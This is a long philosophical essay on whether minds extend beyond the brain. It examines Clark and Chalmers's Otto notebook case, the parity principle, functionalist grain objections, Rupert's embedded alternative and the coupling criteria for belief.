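# Where a Mind Ends: Individuating Mental States and Processes Across Brain, Body and Environment

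## What it means to draw a boundary around a mind

Most philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists have assumed that thinking, remembering and perceiving go on inside the person, and mainly inside the brain. A minority, growing since the 1990s, holds that some of these activities include things beyond the skin. Sprevak (2019), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Extended Cognition*, gives smartphones, pencil-and-paper sums and a spouse who remembers one's appointments as alleged examples. The two sides disagree about what makes something part of a person's mind, and about whether psychologists explain more or less when they move the boundary outwards.

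Few people can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer. In long multiplication, they write one number under the other, and then they can see the first step, which is to put a 6 below the 3 and the 2. With the 6 on the page, they look again and see the next step. After nine small multiplications and some adding, they have 281,946. Rumelhart and colleagues (1986), in *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, used this problem to explain how a brain that is good at recognising patterns and poor at logic could do arithmetic. Each step changes the page, and seeing the changed page prompts the next step. The paper calls the outside environment "a key extension to our mind".

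Adams and Aizawa (2001), who think that all human cognition happens in the brain, describe in *The bounds of cognition* how paper helps someone multiply. Written columns let the person use vision to keep the ones, tens and hundreds apart. The figure to carry is written above the next column, so nobody has to remember it, and the half-finished working shows how far the person has got. In a purely mental sum, memory does all of this. Adams and Aizawa conclude that the person with a pencil has swapped one set of mental capacities for another and is using a tool. Wilson (1994), in *Wide Computationalism*, looks at the same procedure and concludes that multiplying does not take place solely in the head, because storing the symbols is a crucial part of the process and happens on the paper.

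The two sides agree about what happens when someone multiplies on paper. The person recalls that 8 × 3 is 24, moves a hand, writes a small 2 and looks back at it. The two sides disagree about which of these steps belong to the person's thinking. The claim that mental multiplication is the real thing and the paper only an aid needs an argument. Rumelhart and colleagues suggest that people who multiply in their heads mostly do so by imagining the written sum, which would mean that the written method came first. But that concerns the origin of the skill, and someone who holds that thinking happens only in the brain can accept it.

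### States, processes and systems

To individuate something is to say what makes it that thing and not another. This means saying how many such things there are, when we have encountered the same one again, and how far each extends. For minds, the answers depend on what sort of thing we are asking about.

A belief is a state. Someone who learned at seven that 8 × 3 is 24 has believed it ever since, including while asleep. To individuate the belief, one asks what it is about, whose it is, when it began, and what physical record carries it. Working out 343 × 822 is a process that starts, runs through steps and stops. To individuate it, one asks which events are among the steps. The system is what holds the beliefs and does the calculations. It persists between calculations, so one has to ask what belongs to it when no pencil is in use.

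An argument about one of these may not establish anything about the others. In *The extended mind*, the article that set off most of the later debate, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that some cognitive processing extends into the environment, but they grant that beliefs, desires and experiences might still all depend on states of the brain alone. To extend the claim to beliefs, they need a separate argument, about a man named Otto who keeps his facts in a notebook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* describes a version of the view limited to processes, on which leafing through the notebook is part of Otto's remembering but no sentence in it is one of his beliefs. Similarly, the pencilled 2 could be a stage in the calculation without being anybody's belief. A cognitive system that extends into the environment need not have mental states that do so either.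 In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, the most detailed early attack on the idea, Rupert (2004) remarks that we might agree that an animal extends into its surroundings and still not know what follows about the location of its psychological states.

The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. Pöyhönen's *Explanatory power of extended cognition* separates a claim about mental states such as beliefs, which belongs with the everyday language people use to interpret one another, from a claim about cognitive processing, which belongs with scientific explanation. Intuitions about what Otto believes bear on the first claim, but Pöyhönen thinks they count for little in deciding which factors a scientific account of some capacity should include. This seems right, and it means that finding the notebook case absurd is little evidence about whether the process of long multiplication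 extends beyond the brain.

The philosopher Frances Egan argued that two systems performing the same operations on the same symbols are computationally indistinguishable, so two people who match molecule for molecule must also match computationally, whatever their surroundings. Wilson replies that this follows only if the computing system is the individual person. If the system is the person plus the page, then copying the person and changing the page does not copy the system. Equating the person with the system therefore assumes the conclusion. Wilson contrasts Egan's view with that of Gabriel Segal, who allows that wider computing systems could exist but denies that a person and an environment ever in fact form an integrated one, a claim that research could bear on.

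Nothing in biology requires the boundary to be at the skin, either. Adams and Aizawa point out that some spiders inject enzymes into their prey and suck out the result, so part of the spider's digestion happens inside another animal. They say cognition could have extended beyond the body in the same way, but happens not to. Rupert also takes for granted that extended cognition is possible. All three deny that actual human cognition is extended.

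### What a thought is about, and what carries it

Content externalism, an older and better established doctrine with a confusingly similar name, is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. In a 1975 thought experiment, Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical make-up. When a person here and a molecule-for-molecule duplicate there both think "water is wet", the person here is thinking about water and the duplicate about the other liquid, although nothing inside them differs.

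Putnam's conclusion that meanings are not in the head does not imply that thoughts are outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia borrows a comparison from Donald Davidson. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sunburn is still on the skin. In the same way, an outside fact can determine what kind of thing something is without that thing being located outside. Asking where thinking is located means asking about its vehicle, the physical state or process that carries it or carries it out, as distinct from what the thinking is about.

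Suppose the person at the desk is pricing 343 crates of water at 822 cents each. The duplicate on Twin Earth is pricing crates of a different liquid, so their thoughts differ in content. Whether the pencil marks are part of the calculating is a question about vehicles, which Putnam's story does not address. Clark and Chalmers call Putnam's kind of externalism passive and their own active. If someone swapped the liquid in the room now, the calculation would go on as before and would still be about water, because its content depends on the person's past dealings with water. Erasing the carried 2, by contrast, would make the answer wrong. Rupert adds that the two doctrines are logically independent, and he finds that examples like Putnam's play little if any role in arguments for extended cognition.

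### Depending on things and having them as parts

That leaves two hypotheses about vehicles, and most of the debate is over which is right. According to the embedded cognition hypothesis, thinking takes place within the organism but depends heavily, and in ways that psychologists did not expect, on outside props and the structure of the environment. According to the extended cognition hypothesis, outside things are sometimes literally parts of a person's cognitive states or processes. Wheeler, who defends the extended hypothesis, describes it in terms of material vehicles spread over brain, body and world, whose outside parts have the same cognitive status we usually grant the brain.

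The embedded hypothesis is no mere fallback. Rupert gives the example of someone who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other living thing in the room. On an older picture of vision he would keep up a detailed inner model of the room and search it for a match with a stored image of the friend. On the embedded picture he just looks for signs of life, because in this room that is enough. A psychologist who believes the embedded account will posit less machinery in the head and will study how vision exploits such lucky facts. (Usage varies. Menary (2015), in *Mathematical Cognition*, distinguishes a moderate sense of "embedded", on which mental processes causally depend on the environment, from a strong sense, on which some of them join with it in a single system. Rupert's rival to extension is the moderate one.)

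The embedded and extended hypotheses disagree about whether things outside the head only affect thinking or are sometimes part of it. An oven's heat makes a loaf rise but isn't part of the loaf, whereas the flour is. When someone works out the sum on paper, the embedded theorist says that the marks on the page prompt and steady the thinking, while the extended theorist says that writing and reading them is some of the thinking. Much of the dispute is over the charge that defenders of the extended view wrongly conclude that something is part of thinking because it affects thinking. Adams and Aizawa make this charge in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

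Rupert argues that B is not part of A just because we need to know how A relates to B to understand A. Nobody can fully understand Nazi Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Likewise, even if we cannot fully understand human thinking without looking at its setting, as the embedded view holds, it does not follow that the setting is part of the thinking, as the extended view holds.

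Rupert tries to repair the argument on the extended theorist's behalf with the principle that if A's relation to B matters significantly for understanding A, then A and B should be studied together as one unit. This leaves open how much the relation must matter, and for how long. If the threshold is low, almost everything belongs to one system, since everything affects everything else in some way. Other thresholds produce a new system for each passing interaction, most of which last only moments. Either result might be acceptable if it helped the study of cognition, but Rupert's point is that someone would have to show that it did.

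### What counts as explaining more

Both sides ultimately appeal to what helps the study of cognition, but they mean several things by it. Rupert mostly means prediction and generalisation. He asks whether a category is an explanatory kind, one whose members share enough for findings about some to apply to the rest. Short-term memory qualifies, because George Miller's finding that people can hold only about seven items in it applies to people he never tested. A category can also be useful by guiding experiments, as the embedded account of vision does when it leads researchers to look for environmental cues. Clark and Chalmers claim that the extended view guides experiments too, because researchers are now adapting methods once reserved for inner processes to study outer ones.

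Another criterion is simplicity. When a Scrabble player shuffles the tiles on the rack until a word appears, Clark and Chalmers would call the shuffling part of the thought, because they find it needlessly complex to explain the choice of word by inner processes plus a long string of inputs and actions. "In an explanation," they write, "simplicity is power." The last criterion is fit with established results, which Rupert weighs heavily. He expects the extended hypothesis either to lose explanatory power or, at best, to redescribe findings that a more conservative theory already handles easily.

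Simplicity and predictive power can conflict, even in explaining how people multiply. Suppose a psychologist classes carried figures held in the head and carried figures written on paper together as "stored intermediate results". This shortens the account. But the two stores should fail differently, one through distraction or overload and the other through bad handwriting and crooked columns, and the shared category predicts neither kind of mistake. Separating them restores the predictions but makes the account longer. Pöyhönen complains that the parties to the debate had argued about explanatory power for years without a satisfactory account of what it is. Comparing research traditions in the psychology of memory, he finds that inward-looking and outward-looking classifications have different strengths and are often complementary.

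Explanatory success also may not show where thinking takes place. Wheeler reconstructs the case for extension roughly as follows. Cognitive science would explain more if it recognised categories spread over brain, body and world. Our best framework for cognitive science is also our most reliable guide to where the cognitive stops. We should therefore expect the cognitive to extend. Sprevak (2010), in *Inference to the hypothesis of extended cognition*, argues that we cannot infer either the truth or the falsity of extended cognition from its explanatory value, because it has a serious rival that differs from it in truth value. If he is right, comparing the explanatory value of the two hypotheses could tell scientists which classification to work with without settling the metaphysical question.

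### Who has to prove what

Rupert argues that the embedded and extended hypotheses are competing explanations of the same phenomena, and that, other things being equal, we should prefer the embedded one unless the extended one explains them better. His reason is conservatism about theories. The embedded hypothesis keeps the organism as the unit that psychology studies, whereas the extended hypothesis redraws that unit and upsets ordinary judgements about who believes what. He thinks an occasional benefit from wider categories would not be enough to make the extended hypothesis preferable.

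Defenders of extension do not accept that they bear the burden of proof. Clark and Chalmers say that opponents cannot cite the boundary of skin and skull as a reason against extension, because its legitimacy is in dispute, and ask them to produce an important difference between Otto's notebook and an ordinary memory. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Clark's "Material Surrogacy" 2* (2010), Clark sees "no obvious reason" to deny outside material an active role when the right material is present. In *Curing Cognitive Hiccups*, Clark (2007) argues that the conservative view threatens to obscure much that is valuable.

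Rupert's rule is reasonable as a tie-breaker, but it is less clear which view it protects. "Least disturbance" depends on which existing theories one counts, and Clark and Chalmers can point to work in robotics, child development and the study of teams that already treats cognition as continuous with the environment. In those fields, moving the boundary back to the skin might be what disrupts existing theory. Adams and Aizawa agree that being inside the skull cannot be what makes a process cognitive. They set out to say what cognitive processes are like and then to look for where such processes occur. This is more work than holding a default position, and probably a sounder way to defend one. In *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems*, Rupert later added a second argument to his appeal to conservatism. It starts from a theory of what a cognitive system is and does not depend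 on who has the burden of proof.

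## Counting outside processes by the role they play

Clark and Chalmers begin with a person at a computer screen who has to judge whether flat shapes will fit into sockets. In one version, she can only imagine rotating each shape. In another, she can also press a button that rotates it on the screen, which is a little faster. In a third, set in the future, she can use either her imagination or a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer did, and the two make different demands on her attention. Clark and Chalmers think that using the implant is clearly as much a case of thinking as imagining the rotation. Because the implant and the button carry out the same computation, anyone who counts only the implant as thinking needs a reason other than its location inside the skull.

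In the video game Tetris, players steer falling shapes into gaps and can press a button to rotate them. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whose 1994 study Clark and Chalmers rely on, calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. Rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. They also found that players often rotate a shape to find out whether it fits, not just to position it. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make recognition or search easier. A merely pragmatic action changes the world because the change itself is wanted, as when a builder fills a hole in a dam with cement.

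The timings explain why players press the button so readily, but someone who thinks that all the thinking happens in the player's head would also expect this, since people generally use a fast tool when they have one. The support for extension comes from the comparison with the implant, which Clark and Chalmers generalise into the parity principle. According to this principle, if something in the world does a job that we would readily call part of a cognitive process "were it done in the head", then it is part of the cognitive process even though it is outside the head.

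The principle depends on our verdict about the imagined inner case. Akagi (2009), who defends a modest form of extended cognition, points out that it is controversial to count the implant as an example of thinking. Being in the head can't be enough, or a stone lodged in someone's skull would be thinking too. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark tries to help by adding a Martian whose natural equipment includes the same fast-rotating machinery, and he expects us to call what the Martian does mental rotation without hesitation. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* objects that a player who imagines a shape turning is conscious of the turning, whereas a games console is not conscious of anything, and putting one inside a skull would not change that. To avoid this difficulty, the paper compares the screen with an inner mechanism that merely causes the player's conscious picture of the game.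 The two cases then match, but the argument works only for people who already count such a mechanism as mental.

### Otto, Inga and the extra step

Even if some cognitive processing extends beyond the head, beliefs might not, so Clark and Chalmers give a second example. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this before she recalled it, just as people hold most of their beliefs without currently thinking about them. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, writing down new information and looking up old information when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds "53rd Street" in the notebook and walks there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had his belief before he looked, because the notebook entry plays the same role for him as the stored memory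 does for Inga.

Clark and Chalmers then imagine Twin Otto, who is physically the same as Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside them differs. Unlike Putnam's twins, who behaved identically, these two end up on different streets, so the outside difference helps explain what they do.

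But a defender of organism-bound minds can predict both walks. On that account, the two men start with the same belief, that the museum is at the address in the notebook, but they see different pages and so form different beliefs about the street. Clark calls this reply the "Otto 2-step" and says it is still the most common response to the story. Clark and Chalmers answer that one could equally say that Inga wanted to go to the museum, believed that her memory held the address, and then got it from her memory. Nobody says this, because her memory is a constant in her life and mentioning it adds nothing. The notebook is just as constant in Otto's life, and if we mention it here, we must also mention it when explaining countless other things he does. They call this "one step too many". Clark adds that the extra beliefs are psychologically unreal as well as cumbersome, since Otto uses the notebook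 without thinking about it.

This short explanation works well on an ordinary day. But if Otto leaves the notebook in a café, he goes back to look for it instead of setting off for 53rd Street. To explain this, we have to say that he believes his addresses are in the notebook, which is the belief Clark and Chalmers wanted to leave out. He probably had this belief all along, rather than acquiring it when the notebook went missing. If so, the short explanation omits a belief Otto has, although on most days the omission does no harm.

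Or suppose that someone changes 53 to 51 in the notebook overnight. Clark and Chalmers list tampering among their puzzle cases and decline to give a categorical answer. If the entry is Otto's belief, then his belief changed while he slept, although he learned nothing. The longer explanation is that somebody altered the entry and Otto, trusting the notebook as before, went to the wrong street. This is more informative because it identifies what went wrong and implies that correcting the page would send him to the right place.

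The obvious reply is that memory can go wrong too. Clark and Chalmers mention a surgeon who might tamper with Inga's brain. If one did, a good explanation of her walk to 51st Street would mention both her memory and the surgeon. Clark responds similarly to Martin Davies's point that Otto could misread his own handwriting, noting that Inga can misremember because something disturbs her recall. I think the reply shows that Otto and Inga are alike in principle.

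But it also concedes that an explanation should mention the store whenever the store can vary while the person stays the same, which happens far more often with notebooks than with brains. Kim Sterelny argues that people keep notes in a space where others can interfere with them, and so tend to guard against deception. If Otto checks that an entry is in his own handwriting, his beliefs about the notebook affect what he does even on ordinary days. Clark replies that we do not treat everything we perceive so cautiously. So whether the extra step is idle depends on how Otto treats his notebook, which someone could find out by watching him.

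Clark and Chalmers also argue that we *ought* to use the word "belief" so that it covers Otto, because the wider notion is more useful in explanation. Rupert replies, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, that a wider notion is justified only if it explains something the narrower one cannot.

### How much detail a role includes

Saying that an entry and a memory play the same role assumes functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief, a pain or a desire is what it does, not what it is made of. A state's functional role consists of its causes, its interactions with other states and the behaviour it produces. Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, notes that the traditional version is stated in terms of sensory inputs and behavioural outputs, which suggests that the system ends at the body's surface. If functionalists refer instead to the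 inputs and outputs of a system, wherever its edges are, nothing in their theory keeps the system inside the skin. Critics of extended cognition can accept this. *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition* grants that on many versions of functionalism minds could have parts outside the skull, but treats this possibility as much less radical than its advocates imply.

It is difficult to decide what belongs to a mental state's role. In Akagi's deliberately simple account of pain, injury causes pain, which causes distress, a wish for it to stop and efforts to avoid further damage. Suppose that human pain also always warmed the outer layer of the brain slightly. A creature could be in pain without this effect, so the warming is not part of the role. Functionalists have to make such choices for every mental state, and the amount of detail they include is called the grain of the description.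 If they describe Inga's memory as information that she keeps, can get at and acts on, Otto's notebook matches it, but no notebook does if the description includes how her memory fades and reorganises itself. Clark accepts that notebook entries don't change while Otto isn't looking, and claims only that once Otto retrieves them, they guide his reasoning and behaviour as a memory would.

Sprevak argued in 2009 that any grain of functional description coarse enough to count Otto's notebook as part of his mind also counts far too much else. He starts from what he calls the Martian intuition, that there could be intelligent Martians with green slime for neurons, whose pains faded at a different rate from ours and who learned and reacted at different speeds. A description of the mind fine enough to exclude them would be wrong, so the grain must be fairly coarse. For any arrangement of a person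 and a device, we can imagine a Martian with a functionally identical arrangement entirely inside its head. The Martian's arrangement would count as part of its mind, so by the parity principle the person's must count as well.

This reasoning also covers implausible cases. Sprevak imagines someone whose desktop computer has a program that calculates Mayan calendar dates 5,000 years ahead, which its owner never runs. If a Martian had the same ability in its head and never used it, we would still call it one of the Martian's mental abilities. By this reasoning, the computer's owner has it too. Akagi reports other examples from Sprevak: everyone in a library would believe what is in the books, and anyone with a graphing calculator would know integral calculus. Requiring that the person constantly use the outside resource, as Clark and Chalmers do of Otto, does not help, because the Martian never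 uses its calendar ability either.

A finer-grained account of functional roles would exclude the library and the calculator, but it would also exclude Otto's notebook and the Martians. Sprevak concludes that Clark and Chalmers cannot have the modest extension they want. Functionalism implies far more extension than that, and he finds this so implausible that he counts it against functionalism. Anyone who modifies functionalism to avoid this result also loses the argument for extension.

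Wheeler thinks the mistake comes when Sprevak moves the calendar program into the Martian's head. We then judge that the program is part of a mind, though we judged that it wasn't when it was on the desktop, and only its location has changed. The Martian intuition is that creatures unlike us could have minds, and it doesn't follow that everything inside their heads is mental. The parity principle forbids counting a process as mental because it is inside the head, just as it forbids excluding one because it is outside.

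This has some force, but Wheeler admits in a note that the verdict changes if we take the cases in the opposite order. If we start with the Martian, we naturally picture an ability integrated with its perception, memory and reasoning, and we have few qualms about calling it mental. If we start with the desktop, we picture a separate piece of software that anyone could delete. This suggests that we were never imagining two functionally identical systems. If integration with the rest of a mind is part of the role, the unused desktop program doesn't play that role, and a program that was integrated would seem much less absurd as a part of someone's mind. But the defender of extension then has to say how much integration is enough.

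*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* responds differently, by being generous about what it takes to have psychological states at all but stricter about what it takes to have a particular kind, such as human belief. Human belief might require certain relations to consciousness or deliberate judgement, while Martians have their own set of related states. An entry in a human's notebook may then lack the right relations to its owner's other states, and it has no relations to a Martian's. This rules out the library and the calculator without giving up functionalism or denying that Martians have mental states, but it may also exclude Otto's notebook. Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, likewise denies that the functionalism Clark assumes implies extension, and argues that Clark also needs an assumption about the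 nature of mental kinds that he doesn't defend.

Defining mental roles in fine detail does not automatically favour the brain either. Wheeler points out that any mind plausibly needs abilities such as continuing to work, though less well, when damaged, and that these may depend on the kind of fine-grained organisation found in artificial neural networks. A phone running such a network could have that organisation too. So a fine-grained definition excludes notebooks, but whether it excludes every outside device depends on which details it includes.

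### Beliefs and computations

Akagi's own reply is that Sprevak conflates two kinds of role. A computational role is a place in a procedure for transforming information, like the state of a calculator halfway through a sum. A rational role is a place in a web of reasons. Beliefs can justify one another, and someone who notices that two of them conflict is under pressure to give one up. A calculator's states have only computational roles, so it can malfunction but cannot be irrational. Both kinds of role are found within a person. We can ask whether Jones's belief that her coffee mug is in front of her is justified, but it makes no sense to ask this about the visual processing by which she recognises the mug.

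The Tetris argument concerns computational roles, while Otto's story concerns rational ones. Akagi holds that nobody has settled how the two are related, so a conclusion about one does not automatically apply to the other. A computational argument that some processing extends therefore does not imply that visitors to a library believe the contents of its books. This makes Sprevak's examples about belief and knowledge much weaker, but it is less effective against the calendar program, which is an example of processing. Against that example, Akagi adds that carrying out a computation is not enough to make something cognitive, since otherwise every mobile phone would be a cognitive system.

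The distinction also shows how much Otto's case demands. Suppose his notebook has 53rd Street on one page and 51st Street on another. The conflict can remain for years, because nothing prompts Otto to resolve it until he reads both entries. Inga may also have conflicting beliefs that she has never compared, so this does not settle the matter, but how each store handles conflicts is a better place to look for a difference than what it is made of.

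### A parity principle for the other side

*There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* reverses the parity principle. On the reversed principle, a part of the head is not cognitive if it does something we would readily refuse to call cognitive in the outside world. An address on paper in a drawer is not a mental state, so an address stored in Inga's brain isn't one until she brings it to mind. Applied generally, this rule limits the mind to what is currently conscious. Both principles disregard whether something is inside the skull, and both depart far from common sense, which holds that Inga's stored belief is mental and Otto's notebook is not. The paper concludes that only someone who already thinks the mind can extend has a reason to choose Clark and Chalmers's version, so their argument begs the question.

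Clark and Chalmers anticipated part of this, conceding that restricting belief to what is conscious may be the most consistent way to deny Otto his belief, though they call that view extreme. Psychologists also have reason to resist it, because they explain a great deal by unconscious processes, including memory retrieval and language comprehension. But these reasons to reject the reversed principle are not reasons to accept the original, since one can grant that Inga has a stored belief and still hold that her memory and Otto's notebook differ in a way that matters.

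We still need a standard for the cognitive that does not depend on location. Clark takes it from common sense, saying that the parity principle asks what we would think if we found the outside process in biology, without knowing where it actually occurs. Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, doubts that common sense is so impartial. If a protester had stolen the plans of Heathrow's Terminal 5, he argues, nobody would have wondered where part of the architect's mind had gone. Wheeler wants a scientific standard instead, a mark of the cognitive that applies equally to brains and to things outside them. If science supplied such a mark, however, we could apply it directly. As Sven Walter remarks in a passage quoted in Wheeler's *Breaking the Waves*, a process with the mark would be cognitive and a process without it would not, "regardless of any parity reasoning".

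### Outside things that do what brains do badly

Some defenders of the extended mind think it was a mistake to look for likeness between inner and outer processes. In 1998 Gerard O'Brien objected that a notebook stores information as a database does, whereas the brain probably stores it as a neural network does, and so can generalise to new cases and cope with gaps. Wheeler observes that Clark could have dismissed this as a misreading of the parity principle, which compares the notebook with an imagined inner duplicate of it, not with the actual brain. Clark put more weight on the argument that the brain and the world achieve more together than either could alone. The brain supplies abilities that the world usually lacks, such as completing patterns, and the world supplies kinds of storage and manipulation that the brain lacks.

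John Sutton and Richard Menary made the differences between inner and outer processes the main case for extension, now known as the complementarity view. According to Sutton, processes outside the head can differ from those inside it in format, in how they change over time and in function, and still belong to the same thinking system. Menary stresses the skills people acquire for handling external symbols, the rules that make a manipulation correct or incorrect, and how learning these transforms what people can do. Long multiplication on paper fits this view better than it fits the parity principle. The page holds the digits steady while the person recognises the next step, and neither could do the other's part well. Imagining a copy of the page inside the head would do little to explain why the method works.

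On the complementarity view, a mismatch between outside and inside no longer counts against extension. If psychologists showed that notebooks share none of the peculiarities of human memory, Sutton and Menary would not be surprised. But the mismatch does not count in favour of extension either, because unlike things can belong to one body, as a heart and a lung do, or not, as with a hand and a hammer. Wheeler, who supports extension, thinks that complementarity alone cannot establish it. He cites Mark Rowlands's question of why, if outside processes differ so much from inner ones, we should not call them scaffolding around the real thinking. William Bechtel describes people reasoning through neural networks in the head that respond to written symbols on the page, and he seems to regard only the networks as cognitive.

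Wheeler proposes using a theory of cognition that covers both parts. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed in 1976 that a suitably organised physical symbol system, one that combines and rearranges symbols according to rules, has what intelligence requires. If that is right even for some kinds of reasoning, then the network and the page in Bechtel's example are equally parts of one symbol system. Wheeler uses the hypothesis, without claiming it is true, to show that a theory designed to describe brains can also fit something larger. Clark is more doubtful because he expects any such theory to be biased towards the brains that scientists built it to explain.

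A defender of complementarity has to show that unlike parts form a single thinking system rather than a thinker using an instrument. Because the parts do not resemble each other, the evidence has to come from how they are connected: whether the outside part is there when the person needs it, how closely each part responds to the other, and what happens to the person's thinking when someone interferes with the outside part.

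## The coupling and trust criteria

A notebook in a drawer and the notebook in Otto's pocket may contain the same addresses. If only the one in his pocket holds his beliefs, the reason must be something about how he uses it. Near the end of their article, Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's dealings with his notebook that make it, in their view, a clear case of belief:

1. Constant use: when the information in the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
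2. Easy access: the information is directly available to him without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: when he retrieves something from the notebook, he accepts it automatically.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

The constant-use criterion excludes a guidebook that a tourist opens once, and counts against a personal organiser whose owner often answers "I don't know" without looking in it. Easy access excludes a record that is often out of reach when it would be useful. Automatic endorsement excludes sources that people verify before relying on them, such as an unfamiliar website. Past endorsement excludes whatever the person has never read or thought about.

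Clark and Chalmers say that the word "belief" applies less and less clearly as cases lack more of the features on the list, though later writers often treat those features as necessary conditions. In intermediate cases there may be no fact about whether the person has the belief, or the answer may depend on the standards people are using when they ask. Clark and Chalmers add that this does not make the central cases unclear, which seems right, since some men are plainly bald although no exact number of hairs makes a man bald. Still, the list only sorts cases from clear to doubtful and does not fix where the mind stops.

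Clark and Chalmers are confident that constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement matter, but they doubt whether belief requires past endorsement, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. In a footnote, they observe that constant use and past endorsement both seem to make belief depend partly on history. One could remove the history by dropping past endorsement and taking constant use to mean only what Otto is now disposed to do, or keep some history as long as belief depends mainly on present features.

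Whether belief requires past endorsement is an important question, although Clark and Chalmers leave it to a footnote, because they had distinguished their externalism from Putnam's by saying that the relevant external features play an active role in the present. Suppose two men use identical notebooks in the same way, but one wrote down the museum's address himself and a prankster wrote it in the other's. If belief requires past endorsement, only the first man believes the address, even though both now use their notebooks in the same way.

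### How good the connection has to be

Clark and Chalmers argue that the crucial requirement is reliable coupling, meaning that the information is easily available on most of the occasions when the person needs it. The coupling need not be perfect. Otto showers without his notebook and cannot read it in the dark. Inga is also cut off from her memories at times, but nobody says that her beliefs disappear when she sleeps or drinks too much. Someone might object that real thinking uses only what a person can take anywhere, and that notebooks and calculators are too easy to leave behind. Clark and Chalmers agree that the portable abilities of brain and body deserve study in their own right, but people could always carry a calculator, as engineers once carried slide rules on their belts.

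Inga probably has a faster and richer link to her memory than Otto has to a page. Clark and Chalmers argue that this difference alone does not matter. They imagine Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind because of unusual biology or some past misfortune. She may be slower to recall the museum's address, but she still believes the museum is there. They would hesitate to say so only if she had to struggle to retrieve the address, with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist's help, and Otto finds it much more easily and reliably than that.

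Otto also has to look at his notebook, whereas Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that calling this perception assumes that the notebook lies outside the system. If Otto and the notebook form one system, information passes from page to brain much as it passes between parts of a brain. They admit that Otto has a visual experience when he retrieves an address and Inga does not, but they point to the robot in the film *The Terminator*, who sees his memories displayed in his field of vision and presumably still believes them. The example shows that memories one has to see can still be beliefs. The rest of the reply doesn't help either side, because whether Otto perceives the notebook or remembers with it depends on where his mind ends, which is the question at issue.

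Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* criticizes the constant-use criterion because people often fail to think of things they believe, even when those beliefs are relevant. Inga might set off for the museum on a day when it is closed, although she knows its opening hours. A weaker condition would require only that the information guide a person's behaviour once the person has accessed it. But its defenders would have to explain what "accessed" means without appealing to inner consciousness.

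### Five cases

The table applies the conditions to Otto's notebook and four other cases. The second-to-last column gives the result if belief requires only constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement. The last column gives the result if belief also requires past endorsement.

| Case | Constant use | Easy access | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement | Belief without requiring past endorsement? | Belief if past endorsement is required? |
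|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guidebook used once | No | Yes, while he has it | Probably | No | No | No |
| Telephone directory | Yes, for numbers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for every listed number | No |
| Notebook that someone has altered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for the new entry | Yes, for the new entry | No |
| Spouse who remembers for him | Yes, in a very close couple | Usually | Yes | Only for things he once knew | Yes | For some things |

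The verdicts on the notebook and the guidebook are the same whether or not belief requires past endorsement, but the verdicts on the other three cases depend on it. If belief does require it, the altered notebook gives an odd result. The old entry is gone and Otto never endorsed the new one, so he has no belief about the museum's street until he next reads the page, even though he would say as confidently as ever that he had the address.

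Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one spouse's memory could not hold the other's beliefs, if the couple are unusually interdependent. They say this depends on a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility, and do not mention past endorsement. They also suggest that a person's secretary or accountant might hold some of that person's beliefs. But accountants routinely know figures that their clients have never seen, and if belief requires past endorsement, those figures are not among the clients' beliefs.

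### Rupert's dilemma

Rupert uses telephone numbers to argue that Clark and Chalmers have a problem whether or not they require past endorsement. He wrote in 2004, when people could call an operator for any listed number.

Suppose first that belief does not require past endorsement. The operator is always available and easy to reach, and when Otto needs a number, he accepts and acts on whatever the operator tells him. He therefore satisfies the other conditions for every number in the directory. So as long as he remembers how to call the operator, he has a belief about what each listed stranger's number is. Rupert thinks this is absurd. Otto surely believes that the directory lists people's numbers, but this result also puts a record of each particular number in his mind, just as his notebook supposedly holds his belief about the museum.

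If belief does require past endorsement, Otto does not believe most of these numbers, because he has never thought about them. But Rupert sees two problems with this requirement. First, people can acquire ordinary beliefs without being aware of doing so, so it would be arbitrary to demand conscious endorsement only for beliefs stored outside the body. Second, conscious endorsement happens inside the organism. If an entry cannot become a belief until Otto consciously endorses it, the boundary between organism and environment has a special status, which defenders of extension had denied.

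Defenders could accept this. Their hypothesis is only that some parts of cognitive states are outside the organism, and it allows inner consciousness to determine which ones. Rupert grants that this is consistent, but thinks it leaves little reason to prefer the extended hypothesis to the embedded one. If inner consciousness is the final authority, it is more natural to say that Otto is using a tool. It does not help to suppose that endorsement is itself partly external, an idea Clark has distanced himself from. Someone might then count as having endorsed information merely because they would accept it if they came across it, and Otto would again believe the whole directory.

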